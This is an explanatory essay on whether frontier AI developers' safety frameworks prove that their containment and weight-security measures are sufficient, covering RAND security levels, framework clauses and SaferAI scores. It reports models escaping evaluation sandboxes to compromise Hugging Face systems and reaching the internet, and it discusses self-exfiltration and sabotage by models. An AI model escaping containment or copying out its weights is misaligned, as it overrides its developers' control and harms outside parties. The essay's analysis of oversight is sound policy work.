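# Whether frontier safety frameworks show that containment measures are sufficient, and what proof would take

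## What containment means in a frontier safety framework

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable ("frontier") models, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical systems, and models that act outside their developer's control. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind calls its own the Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its approach to "tracking and preparing for frontier capabilities that create new risks of severe harm". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines such a policy as one that outlines the company's risk management practices and also justifies how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level, which is much harder to do.

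### The Seoul commitments and the rule the frameworks share

METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first such policy followed that September. The larger push came in May 2024, when the British and South Korean governments announced at the AI summit in Seoul that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu.ai.

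*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which AGORA hosts in plain text, is voluntary. The signatories agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in February 2025. In these they would set thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable "unless adequately mitigated" and explain how they would stay below them, including through "robust security controls for unreleased model weights". They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if no mitigation could keep its risks below the thresholds.

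The companies promised to develop AI responsibly and to "demonstrate how they have achieved this by publishing a safety framework", so publication itself serves as the demonstration. They also promised to keep developing and deploying only if "they assess" that the residual risk (the risk left after all protective measures) stays below the threshold, so each company assesses its own risk.

Four more companies signed later, and by December 2025 twelve had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most of the twelve frameworks require that if a model reaches a capability threshold, its protection must reach a matching security threshold. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability. At OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology, for instance, a model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. A security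 threshold is the standard that the developer's security measures must together meet from then on.

Not all of the twelve policies tie security to a model's capabilities. METR found capability thresholds in nine of them and commitments on weight security in eleven. Cohere and NVIDIA promise to secure their weights but name no level of capability that would trigger any measures, and Naver has neither a threshold nor a commitment on weight security. Where security requirements exist, they can stop work. In August 2026, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra, its new flagship model, wherever that work did not yet meet strengthened security requirements. Companies can also change their rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in the same month that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework.

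The clearest statement of the logic comes from outside the companies. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, start from a risk tolerance, the amount of risk that society (or, failing that, the developer) will accept. They pair a measurable sign of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, with a measurable sign of protection. Put in symbols, let R(c, k) be the risk from a model of capability c behind protection of strength k, and let T be the tolerance. The developer then has to find the smallest k for which

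R(c, k) ≤ T

and reach it before capability reaches c. Any two of the three quantities fix the remaining one. Campos and colleagues offer an invented example: if a model solves 60% of the problems in Cybench, a hacking benchmark, the developer must hold security level 3 on the scale of the research institute RAND, so that the chance of economic damage on the scale of $500 million stays under 1% a year.

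Most frameworks contain a c and some description of k, but few contain a usable T. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes capability thresholds, which mark what a model can do, from risk thresholds, which set how much risk is too much. A risk threshold might require, for example, that the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. A developer can measure a model's capabilities without knowing how much risk is too much.

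### Why nobody can take back a theft

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and for practical purposes they are the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can restrain customers with filters, identity checks, logs and the power to close accounts. These controls are separate from the weights, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without them. RUSI (2026), the British defence institute, describes openly released models as ones that anyone can "run, fine-tune or inspect". Someone who steals the weights can do the same. Fine-tuning is further training, so a thief can also try to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model.

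A developer cannot revoke stolen model weights the way it can change a stolen password. The thief can run the model without the developer's cooperation, and the developer cannot patch the stolen copy or switch it off. Police might seize the thief's servers, but nobody could establish that no other copies remained.

Running a large model takes expensive hardware, which limits who can benefit from stolen weights, and newer models will overtake the stolen one, which limits for how long. But the developer cannot undo the theft. A developer can repair a filter after seeing it fail, whereas the first theft of weights may be the one that matters, so evidence that the weights are secure has to exist beforehand.

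### Containment, deployment measures and assurance

Campos and colleagues describe containment measures as one of three kinds of protection. These are "largely information security measures" that control who has access to the model. For loss-of-control risks, they also include containing a model that acts as an agent. Their examples are extreme isolation of the machines that store weights, strict lists of permitted programs, and programmes against insider threats.

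Deployment measures apply to people who use the model through the developer's own service. They include filters on inputs and outputs, training that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and checks on customers' identities. A developer can gauge them by how often users get around them, for example by counting successful "jailbreaks" per month. These measures don't stop someone who steals the model, because a thief can run it without using the developer's service.

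Assurance processes are meant to provide positive evidence that the model itself will not cause harm, even though it could. For example, researchers might read a model's internal workings well enough to detect deception reliably. Campos and colleagues noted that, as of early 2025, nobody had demonstrated such a process with strong guarantees for large language models.

This last gap makes containment more important. OpenAI explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it cannot yet fully rely on alignment (roughly, a model's disposition to do what people intend). While a model is still in research, the company therefore relies heavily on security and on sandboxes, which are closed computing environments that restrict what the model can reach. If these fail while nobody can yet vouch for the model, monitoring is the main safeguard left.

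### Three routes out

An outside thief has to gain access by breaking into a network, stealing a login or tampering with a supplier. Encryption and network barriers are meant to stop such thieves. An insider already has access granted by the company, and encryption does little against someone who holds a key. Useful controls against insiders include requiring a second person's approval, screening staff and logging what they do.

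The remaining route is the model's own actions. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter post about models that companies use internally, treats the model as a possible insider and warns of one that seeks to "exfiltrate itself from company systems", meaning copy its own weights out. The *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, explains how OpenAI meets new legal requirements. It likewise lists running models in sandboxes with restricted outgoing traffic under "Insider threats", alongside staff screening and training.

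The analogy with employees is a poor guide to controls, although a model at work inside a company does have legitimate access. A background check gives a company no information about a model, and fear of prosecution presumably does not deter one. A model can also run in many copies at once, and in a hacking evaluation the developer deliberately sets it to look for security holes. A programme that works well against disloyal employees could therefore leave this route unprotected, so it is worth asking about separately.

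### When the agent leaves and the weights stay

An AI agent is a model that works through software tools. The model writes a command, a program runs it on a computer, and the model reads the result and writes the next command. The model's weights can be in one data centre while the commands run in a test environment elsewhere. An agent can therefore break out of the test environment and act on other people's computers while its weights stay where they are.

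Something close to this has reportedly happened. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that in July 2026, models in an internal hacking evaluation got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This raises the question of whether containment has failed in the pure case, where the weights never move.

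Whether containment failed in the pure case depends on the definition. Stelling and colleagues define containment as security controls "to prevent model theft or self-exfiltration". Neither has happened, so by that definition containment did not fail. The glossary of Campos and colleagues defines it as "controlling access to the AI system", which probably gives the same answer, because no unauthorised person gained access to anything. But their main text also includes containing an agentic model, and on that reading containment plainly failed. The two papers have largely the same authors, and Stelling and colleagues say they take their terms from Campos and colleagues. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, uses "containment" to mean isolating the environments where models are trained and tested.

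The wider reading is better because the people whose computers the agent broke into were harmed, and an agent loose on the developer's own network has roughly the access that someone trying to steal the weights would want. A containment measure is therefore best understood as a security measure meant to stop a model from being stolen or from getting out by its own actions.

The drawback of the wide definition is that it uses one word for two rather different events, an agent's escape and the theft of a model's weights. A developer can halt an escaped agent by switching off the model behind it, which still runs on the developer's machines, although this does not undo any damage already done outside. The developer cannot halt a stolen copy. A framework whose security threshold covers only stolen weights could therefore be fully met even when an agent escapes. METR's figure of eleven policies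 out of twelve concerns unauthorised access to weights and does not cover agents.

### Four claims about a containment measure

"We protect our models" can mean any of four things:

1. The measure exists.
2. The developer has installed it everywhere it should be.
3. It works.
4. All the measures together are enough to meet the security threshold.

The existence of containment measures is the easiest thing to establish about them. OpenAI's governance framework lists many, including encryption of weights, approval by more than one person and detailed logging, and a reader has little reason to doubt that they exist.

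A containment measure can exist without covering everything it should. A company might require two people's approval for access to weights on its main servers but forget a backup copy on a research cluster, which a thief could then take. OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it monitors frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, including all internal ones that use tools. This implies that some other settings are not monitored.

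A measure can also be in place and still fail. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model that reached the live internet in September 2026 through a misconfigured DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes. A claim about "the safeguards" in general would not distinguish the control that failed from the monitoring that worked.

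That episode also shows why sufficiency is a separate claim. Containment can be sufficient even if one layer fails, because the others may still stop the attack, and it can be insufficient even if every control works, because an attacker needs only one route that no control covers. Layers can also share a weakness. Suppose a thief must get past two safeguards that each stop nine attempts in ten. If they fail independently, one attempt in a hundred succeeds. If both depend on the same login system, whoever breaks that system gets past both, and as many as one attempt in ten could succeed. Testing each safeguard alone would give the same results in both cases.

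Judging whether containment measures are "enough" also requires a defined risk tolerance. In aviation, the regulator sets one. Campos and colleagues cite the American rule that catastrophic failures must occur less than once per billion flight hours. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. A developer without one might still show that its measures meet its own security threshold, which is what the fourth claim asserts. That would not establish that the threshold is high enough, and Campos and colleagues concede that current quantitative methods cannot rigorously show that meeting such thresholds keeps risk within tolerance.

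OpenAI addresses sufficiency directly. It wrote in November 2026 that at each stage of a model's development, "we evaluate whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access". This statement shows that the company asks the right question, but not that its protections are sufficient. By 1 December Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead the company, had proposed that developers should have to prove their safeguards adequate each time a model is about to cross a set capability threshold, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. They left open how anyone would enforce this requirement. Evidence that a measure exists, covers every system or passes its own test would not be enough on its own to prove that safeguards are sufficient.

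## What the security thresholds require

A developer can show that its containment measures are sufficient only by judging them against a threshold they could fail to meet. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". This condition doesn't include a test, so if training starts in January, outsiders will learn that Anthropic was satisfied but not what would have led it to extend the delay.

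Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had also raised the security standard it requires before training, set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number of fixes shows that Anthropic did a great deal of work, but not how many issues remain or whether any of them would let someone reach the weights. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse a model depends partly on how its developer tests the safeguards, and such tests require a standard.

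### What a threshold has to name

A usable security threshold names the asset to protect, the attacker and its resources, the period over which the protection must hold, and the chance of success that the developer will tolerate. For an attacker A, an asset X, a period t and a tolerated chance p, the requirement is

P(A obtains X within t) ≤ p

A hypothetical threshold might require that a group of ten experienced hackers with $1 million have no more than a 5% chance of copying the model's weights within a year. A developer could fail this requirement if testers with those resources got in, or if an analyst found a route that raised the odds well above 5%.

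A threshold that leaves out one of these quantities is much harder to fail. For example, if weights are the only asset it covers, a company can still meet it after a thief copies its training methods, although those methods may help the thief build a similar model. In a report on protecting such methods, RAND points out that they are far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise.

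The period matters because risk accumulates. A 5% chance of theft each year becomes about 14% over three years. The number of attackers matters even more. If twenty such groups each made an independent attempt in the same year, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent. A defence that stops one group will often stop the others too, so the true figure would probably be lower. But a developer cannot undo the first theft, so it should limit the combined chance, which a threshold written for a single attacker does not do.

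### RAND's five levels

Most discussions of weight security use the scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, defined by the strength of the attack that a system should withstand.

| Level | Attack to withstand | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
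| SL2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Organised cybercrime and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

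This is much better than a promise of "strong security" because it specifies an asset and an attacker and quantifies the attacker's resources. The times in the table are of limited use because they describe how long the attacker works on one operation, and a developer also needs to know how long the weights must stay safe.

The scale uses words rather than numbers to set the tolerated chance of a successful attack. A system at one of the lower four levels can "likely" thwart the attack in question. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) uses weaker wording for SL5, describing protection that "could plausibly thwart" the top operations of the most capable institutions. The weaker wording reflects how hard SL5 is to achieve. In ordinary English, a system that a criminal gang could break into 40% of the time would still "likely" stop the gang, but few people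 would accept those odds for a model that can help someone make a biological weapon.

Nevo and colleagues also proposed measures for each level. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack vectors. These are methods such as bribing an employee or tampering with a supplier's software. The researchers estimated how feasible each vector would be for each class of attacker, then recommended "preliminary benchmark security systems that roughly achieve each level". Each level therefore specifies both an attacker to stop and measures that experts believe would roughly stop it. A developer that has installed the measures still has to show that they stop the attacker.

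Work on SL5 has gone furthest towards turning the description of an attacker into engineering requirements. Thiergart and colleagues released a first revision of their standard for AI data centres in May 2026. Three months later, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposed purpose-built facilities for running trained models, with strictly separated systems, one-way hardware links, and mathematically verified communication protocols. These proposals would make it easier to tell whether a company has built an SL5 facility, but inspecting the facility could not establish whether it would withstand a $1 billion attack by a state.

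### The 262 controls for SL3

SL3 is the nearer target for most developers. In August 2026, RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* proposed 262 security controls to protect weights against organised cybercrime and insiders. Each control is a specific safeguard, such as requiring two people to approve access to weights. The researchers adapted the controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's large catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, and designed them so that a company could install them in stages within 6 to 12 months.

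According to RAND's summary, the controls "address 31 high-feasibility attack vectors". The summary doesn't explain how controls were matched to vectors, and it reports no trial in which attackers as capable as those the controls are meant to stop tried to get past the full set. RAND puts its research reports through peer review, which can catch an overlooked vector or a control that makes no sense, but isn't a substitute for an attack on a working system.

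Even a perfect match would show only that every listed vector has at least one relevant control. That is worth having, since a vector with no controls is an obvious gap, but a relevant control can still stop only half the attempts that use the vector.

Attackers also combine methods, and two vectors may succeed together even if the controls would stop either one alone. For example, a bribed employee might switch off the alarm that would have caught tampered software. The 31 vectors form 465 possible pairs, before counting longer attack paths. A list organised by vector gives no assurance about these combinations unless somebody works through them.

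The restriction to "high-feasibility" vectors is reasonable, because a company with a year to improve its security should deal with the most likely attacks first. But feasibility changes. Mathur reports that Amodei considers Anthropic's 18,000 issues representative of what AI systems are now finding across the industry. Criminals can use AI to look for flaws too. A vector that needed a state's resources when RAND made its estimates might be within a criminal gang's reach a year later, and a developer that had installed all 262 controls would then no longer be protected against the attacker that defines SL3.

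A company that started from nothing on the day its model crossed a capability threshold would spend the next 6 to 12 months below SL3. It could stop work in the meantime, but it would probably fall behind, since Amodei describes leading American developers as often only a few months apart. A framework that requires SL3 at a threshold is therefore realistic only if the developer starts building its security long before its model reaches that threshold.

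### Outcomes and lists of controls

A threshold can state an outcome, for example "organised criminals are unlikely to steal the weights". It can also state a list of controls, for example "the company encrypts the weights, requires two approvals for access and logs every use".

Everybody cares about the outcome, but it is very hard to check. Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% chance of success per attack and hires attackers to show that its systems meet that limit. It would need 59 attacks, all of them failures, to rule out a higher success rate with 95% confidence, since 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. At SL3, each attack would occupy ten professionals for months and cost up to $1 million. The developer would also have to leave its systems unchanged throughout, and no AI company does that. In practice, the case for an outcome has to rest on fewer tests and a lot of argument.

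A list is much easier to check. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it logs changes to its policy, still shows a list from October 2024 of the security measures that it planned for dangerous models. It has 17 headings. They include allowing only approved programs on staff computers, planting fake model weights to lure intruders into revealing themselves, and sweeping offices for listening devices. An auditor could go through such a list with a pen. (Anthropic described the plans as non-binding, so this list was never a threshold.)

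The auditor could also tick every item and miss the route a thief would take, so a developer can meet a list in full and still fail to contain its model. For example, if a thief corrupted a program that Anthropic had approved, the rule that only approved programs may run would still let it run, and the thief could use it to steal the weights.

Lists of controls also go out of date. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in September 2023, language models were "essentially chat interfaces", as it said when explaining its 2026 rewrite. They now browse the web, write and run code, and take many steps on their own, which a list written for chatbots would hardly have covered.

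Anthropic has moved steadily away from lists of controls for this reason. In October 2024 it made its security requirements "less prescriptive and more outcome-focused". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) calls a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid". The company prefers to describe what sort of argument a developer should make and which attackers it should cover.

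The complaint that a list is too rigid is fair, but if a developer replaces its list with an argument, someone has to judge whether the argument is adequate. Anthropic acknowledges that developers' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly, and it thinks the best remedy would be for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate. Until someone takes that role, a developer that makes this change judges its own argument, and outsiders no longer have a list they can check.

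It is better to use both an outcome and a list of security measures. The outcome should be the threshold, because a list can't be a goal in itself. The list should be the developer's claim about how it will reach that outcome, and somebody should test that claim. RAND's work on SL3 supplies an attacker and a list of measures, but somebody still needs to test whether those measures would stop that attacker.

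### What seven frameworks ask for

The table lists the main security clauses in seven developers' frameworks. Anthropic's row describes version 3.4, and the other rows describe the versions in force in December 2025, when METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Google DeepMind has since moved from version 3.0 to 3.1, and OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, so parts of their rows may no longer apply.

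| Developer | Security that the framework requires | Attackers left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | At least its existing "ASL-3" protections once a model can help make chemical or biological weapons | Sophisticated insiders, and insiders working for a state |
| Google DeepMind | Protection roughly in line with SL2 for help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for speeding up AI research and SL4 for automating it | At SL2, organised crime, insiders and states |
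| OpenAI | "Appropriate security controls" at its High threshold; at Critical, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk even during development | The threshold clause names no attackers |
| Meta | At its critical threshold, access for a few experts only, and protection against hacking as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable | The clause names no attackers |
| Microsoft | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; at critical risk, its strongest safeguards, which need further development | At high risk, states |
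| Amazon | Measures to prevent unauthorised access to weights once a model crosses a critical threshold | The clause names no attackers |
| xAI | Security sufficient to stop a motivated attacker who does not work for a state | States |

None of these clauses states what chance of theft is acceptable or over what period. Microsoft and xAI name an attacker, so a theft could show that they had missed their thresholds. For example, xAI could not claim to have met its threshold if a criminal gang stole its weights. Google DeepMind uses the attackers in RAND's scale, but protection "roughly in line" with a level leaves room for disagreement about how far short a company may fall.

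It would be much harder to show that OpenAI had failed, because OpenAI itself judges whether its controls are "appropriate". Meta's clause has a different weakness, because it requires only commercially practicable measures and sets no limit on the risk. Meta could leave out a measure that costs too much and still comply, even if nothing cheaper would stop the theft.

The frameworks also differ in how much protection they call for against a given danger. Microsoft rates a model as high risk if, for example, it gives someone with a science education meaningful help in producing a known chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such a model must be secured against most cybercrime groups. Google DeepMind has a similar threshold, for models that help people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with such weapons, but it asks for SL2, a defence against opportunists. Google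 DeepMind could satisfy its own framework with protection that would fail Microsoft's. Either at least one company has misjudged what this danger requires, or they have different tolerances for risk that neither has written down.

Policies also differ on what happens when a developer misses its threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment, but none for halting development, in the policies of Amazon and xAI. Holding back a release is effective against misuse by customers but does little against theft, because a thief can steal the weights as soon as training produces them.

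### How Anthropic's threshold changed

Anthropic's threshold is the easiest to follow over time because the company logs the changes to its policy and usually gives a reason for each. ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is its name for a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* had a section on the ASL-3 security standard and another on how the company would decide whether its safeguards met that standard.

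That version took effect on 14 May 2025 and narrowed the standard. Anthropic had previously left out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning very capable employees whom a state has recruited or coerced. It now left out every insider working for a state, and every sophisticated insider whether or not a state was involved. The change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic first had to meet it, later that month, when it released Claude Opus 4 as its first ASL-3 model and published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

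The timing looks bad, but Anthropic gave reasons for it. The weapons risk that ASL-3 covers requires many people to get an unguarded model. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the model's refusals for almost any request, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so Anthropic thought they added little risk. It thought the danger from models that automate AI research came mainly from sabotage by the models themselves, which doesn't require anyone to take the weights.

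The point about sabotage is sound. The argument about large numbers is weaker, because one employee who posted the weights online would at once give everyone with suitable hardware a model without safeguards, and Anthropic could not recall it. Few employees could carry out the theft, which makes it less likely, but it would do as much damage as any other theft. Without a figure for the tolerated chance of theft, nobody can tell whether the exclusion was justified.

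The larger change came with version 3.0 in February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

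The difference between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself matters most for a model that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. For such a model, Anthropic recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", which is enough to stop most state operations. Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It could carry out this plan in full and still have weaker security than it thinks the danger requires.

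The two columns also differ greatly on insiders. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, a developer be able to argue that no insider, including the chief executive, could use its models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan for that stage includes logging all critical development work and using AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people and models. Anthropic does not guarantee how much safety these measures would provide, though they may be a good defence.

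The recommended security level also depends on politics. A developer should calibrate its security to the strongest plausible attackers outside any credible safety regime, and members of such a regime need not treat one another as threats to their weights. If a powerful state joined, the requirement could fall without any change in the model or in that state's ability to steal it. This makes sense if the regime restrains its members in practice, so an assessor would have to judge the regime as well as the developer's security.

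*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, cautiously sides with Anthropic. GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice, though it worries that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. That seems right as a judgement of Anthropic's candour. But the rewrite is a loss for anyone trying to establish whether containment measures are sufficient, because a developer can't be held to recommendations it never promised to follow.

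Some binding conditions remain. Anthropic will delay further work if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that can automate AI research and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level can make such arguments, it will match their protections or wait until it can. Outside these situations, Anthropic may still pause whenever it sees fit, as version 3.1 made explicit. Amodei described the November 2026 delay as voluntary and not prompted by any incident. That is to the company's credit, but it also leaves the company free to end the delay on its own judgement.

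## What the frameworks publish as proof

Anthropic explains its security thresholds at unusual length, but the explanation doesn't show that it meets them. In a study from SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, Stelling and colleagues looked for evidence in the frameworks that developers meet their thresholds. The March 2026 version of the study grades the twelve frameworks that developers published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria, one of which is proof that containment measures are sufficient. No developer got more than half marks on that criterion.

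### How SaferAI graded the frameworks

The criteria turn the risk management framework by Campos and colleagues into a checklist. One researcher scored most of the criteria, another scored those on governance, and two more checked all the scores for consistency. Scoring 12 developers on 65 criteria produced 780 scores. The team published each score with the supporting quotations, the reasoning and a suggestion for improvement, so readers can see exactly where they disagree.

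Each score is one of seven marks from 0% to 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the topic, 25% for limited information, 50% for decent information with important gaps, and 100% for meeting the highest possible standard. A promise that begins "we may consider" scores lower than one that begins "we will". The scores measure how well a document covers a topic, so 50% for proof does not mean that a developer's containment has an even chance of working.

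There are some reasons to be cautious about these scores. The people who devised the benchmark also did most of the grading. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, which came third overall. A few totals differ slightly between the main text and the appendix (Anthropic has 34% in one and 35% in the other), but the marks for proof are the same in both.

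### What would count as proof

A developer meets the criterion for proof (3.1.1.2) if its containment measures "are shown to actually satisfy the relevant containment KCI threshold". A containment KCI (key control indicator) threshold is another name for a security threshold. A developer that cannot show that its measures meet the threshold may instead give evidence, with confidence levels, that they are likely to. Either way, it must have the evidence before a model crosses the capability threshold. A developer that has only a process for gathering proof can get up to 50% credit.

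This is less demanding than the word "proof" suggests. Suppose a developer tolerates a 5% chance that an attack by organised criminals succeeds. It hires five teams of similar skill to attack its systems, and all five fail. It could then claim about 23% confidence that the true success rate is below 5%, since 1 − 0.95^5 is about 0.23. That is weak evidence, since 95% confidence would take 59 failed attacks in a row, but readers would know how weak it was, which they wouldn't if the developer wrote only that it tests its security regularly.

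Stelling and colleagues' matching criterion for deployment measures includes an example of good evidence. A developer might write that a certain amount of training to refuse harmful requests would let it reach its target of 99.9% resistance to jailbreaks, and cite the experiments that support this. They found no such proof for deployment measures in any framework either.

The criterion is badly worded in one place. It requires proof "prior to their implementation", which would mean before the developer installs the measures, but then defines this as before the model crosses the capability threshold. A developer could finish its defences a year before that point and have people attack them for months in between. Only the later deadline makes sense, because nobody can attack defences that don't exist yet.

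### The scores

The table sets the marks for proof beside three related ones from the study's appendix.

| Developer | States a security threshold | Describes its measures | Proves that they meet the threshold | Has outsiders verify this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 50% | 90% | 50% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 10% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
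| G42 | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 50% | 75% | 10% | 10% |
| Meta | 75% | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| Cohere | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| Magic | 50% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Amazon's 50% is the most a developer can get without supplying proof, so none of the twelve developers has supplied it. Stelling and colleagues list this missing proof among the gaps that all twelve share.

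A proof has to connect a threshold to the measures meant to meet it, and no developer scores above 50% on both. G42 has the clearest threshold. It wants it to be "highly unlikely" that criminals, terrorists or states could obtain its model weights, but it describes its measures only moderately well. Amazon describes its measures better than its threshold. OpenAI describes measures for its High threshold in some detail but, according to the study, declines to state how much containment would be sufficient. Without that statement, it would be hard for OpenAI to prove that its containment is sufficient, however good its security is.

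Anthropic has the highest overall score in the study at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and the median is 18%. These scores are a poor guide to proof of containment, which makes up only 1.75% of the total under the study's weights.

Even the overall mark for containment measures mostly reflects description rather than proof. Amazon gets 74% for containment, and only 20 of those points come from its half marks for proof. NVIDIA gets 30% with no proof. Verification by outsiders didn't change any developer's score, because the mark for it can replace the combined mark for description and proof only if it is higher, and it never was.

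According to the study, a developer could score 51% overall, almost three times the median, by copying the best practice among its peers on every criterion. It would still have no proof that its containment measures are sufficient, because the highest score for proof is Amazon's 50%.

### Why Amazon got 50%, Google DeepMind 25% and xAI nothing

Amazon's framework spends nearly three pages on security. It names the encryption standard Amazon uses and the certification of its key management service. It also describes internal processes for deciding whether containment measures are sufficient. Amazon is the only one of the twelve to say it uses "formal methods to ensure correctness of security-critical components and subsystems", meaning mathematical proofs that software, as modelled, behaves as specified.

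Amazon doesn't tie any of this to its own threshold, which is to prevent unauthorised access to the weights of a model with critical capabilities. Stelling and colleagues think that formal methods could probably supply the missing proof. This seems optimistic to the extent that the threshold depends on people. A proof that the login software is correct would be useful, but it wouldn't show how likely an employee with a valid login is to take a bribe. Half marks seem about right, because Amazon has real evidence about some parts of its security but hasn't used it to argue that its security as a whole is sufficient.

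Google DeepMind scored 25%, although it states its thresholds in terms of RAND's levels and gives reasons for them. For example, it argues that a model capable of advancing AI research needs much stronger security because thieves could use it to build still more powerful models. That is an argument for where the threshold is set, but it doesn't show that Google DeepMind's own systems reach it. For that, the framework only mentions testing, which earned it the 25%.

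Google DeepMind already uses a tool that could fill this gap, the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The company uses safety cases for the safeguards on its deployed models but has not extended them to security. Its commitment to updating them has also weakened. In version 2.0 of its framework, it firmly committed to updating the safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models. In version 3.0, it wrote that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary" by monitoring after release.

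xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and gave no details, so it got 0% for describing its measures and 0% for proof. Its threshold names an attacker, so a reader knows whom xAI intends to stop but has no idea how.

xAI has also withdrawn a commitment that would have produced some evidence. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it committed to having outside teams attack its safeguards. By August this had become a statement that xAI "may" give such teams unredacted versions of its publications. A team with an unredacted document can check what xAI claims, but it learns little about whether a safeguard works unless it can also attack it.

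### What the promises of outside verification cover

Under the study's next criterion, a developer should use an outside process, such as a security audit, to establish that its containment measures meet the threshold before the model becomes dangerous. The developer should also explain how it picks the experts and guarantees their independence. Anthropic got 25% because it planned independent audits but had not made them mandatory. OpenAI also got 25% because it required independent security audits at its High threshold but gave no detail for Critical, the more dangerous level.

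Anthropic scores much higher, 75%, on a more general criterion about involving external auditors, and G42 scores 90%. The two criteria are easy to confuse, but an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its framework without assessing whether the framework's measures would stop the attackers in question. A developer can promise that kind of audit in good faith even if nobody outside the company has judged whether its containment is sufficient.

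Even the right kind of audit needs enough access to company information. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that the best current outside assessments of AI companies still lack features that are normal in older industries, such as auditors who draw extensively on non-public information. Without this access, an auditor has to rely heavily on the same documents that SaferAI read.

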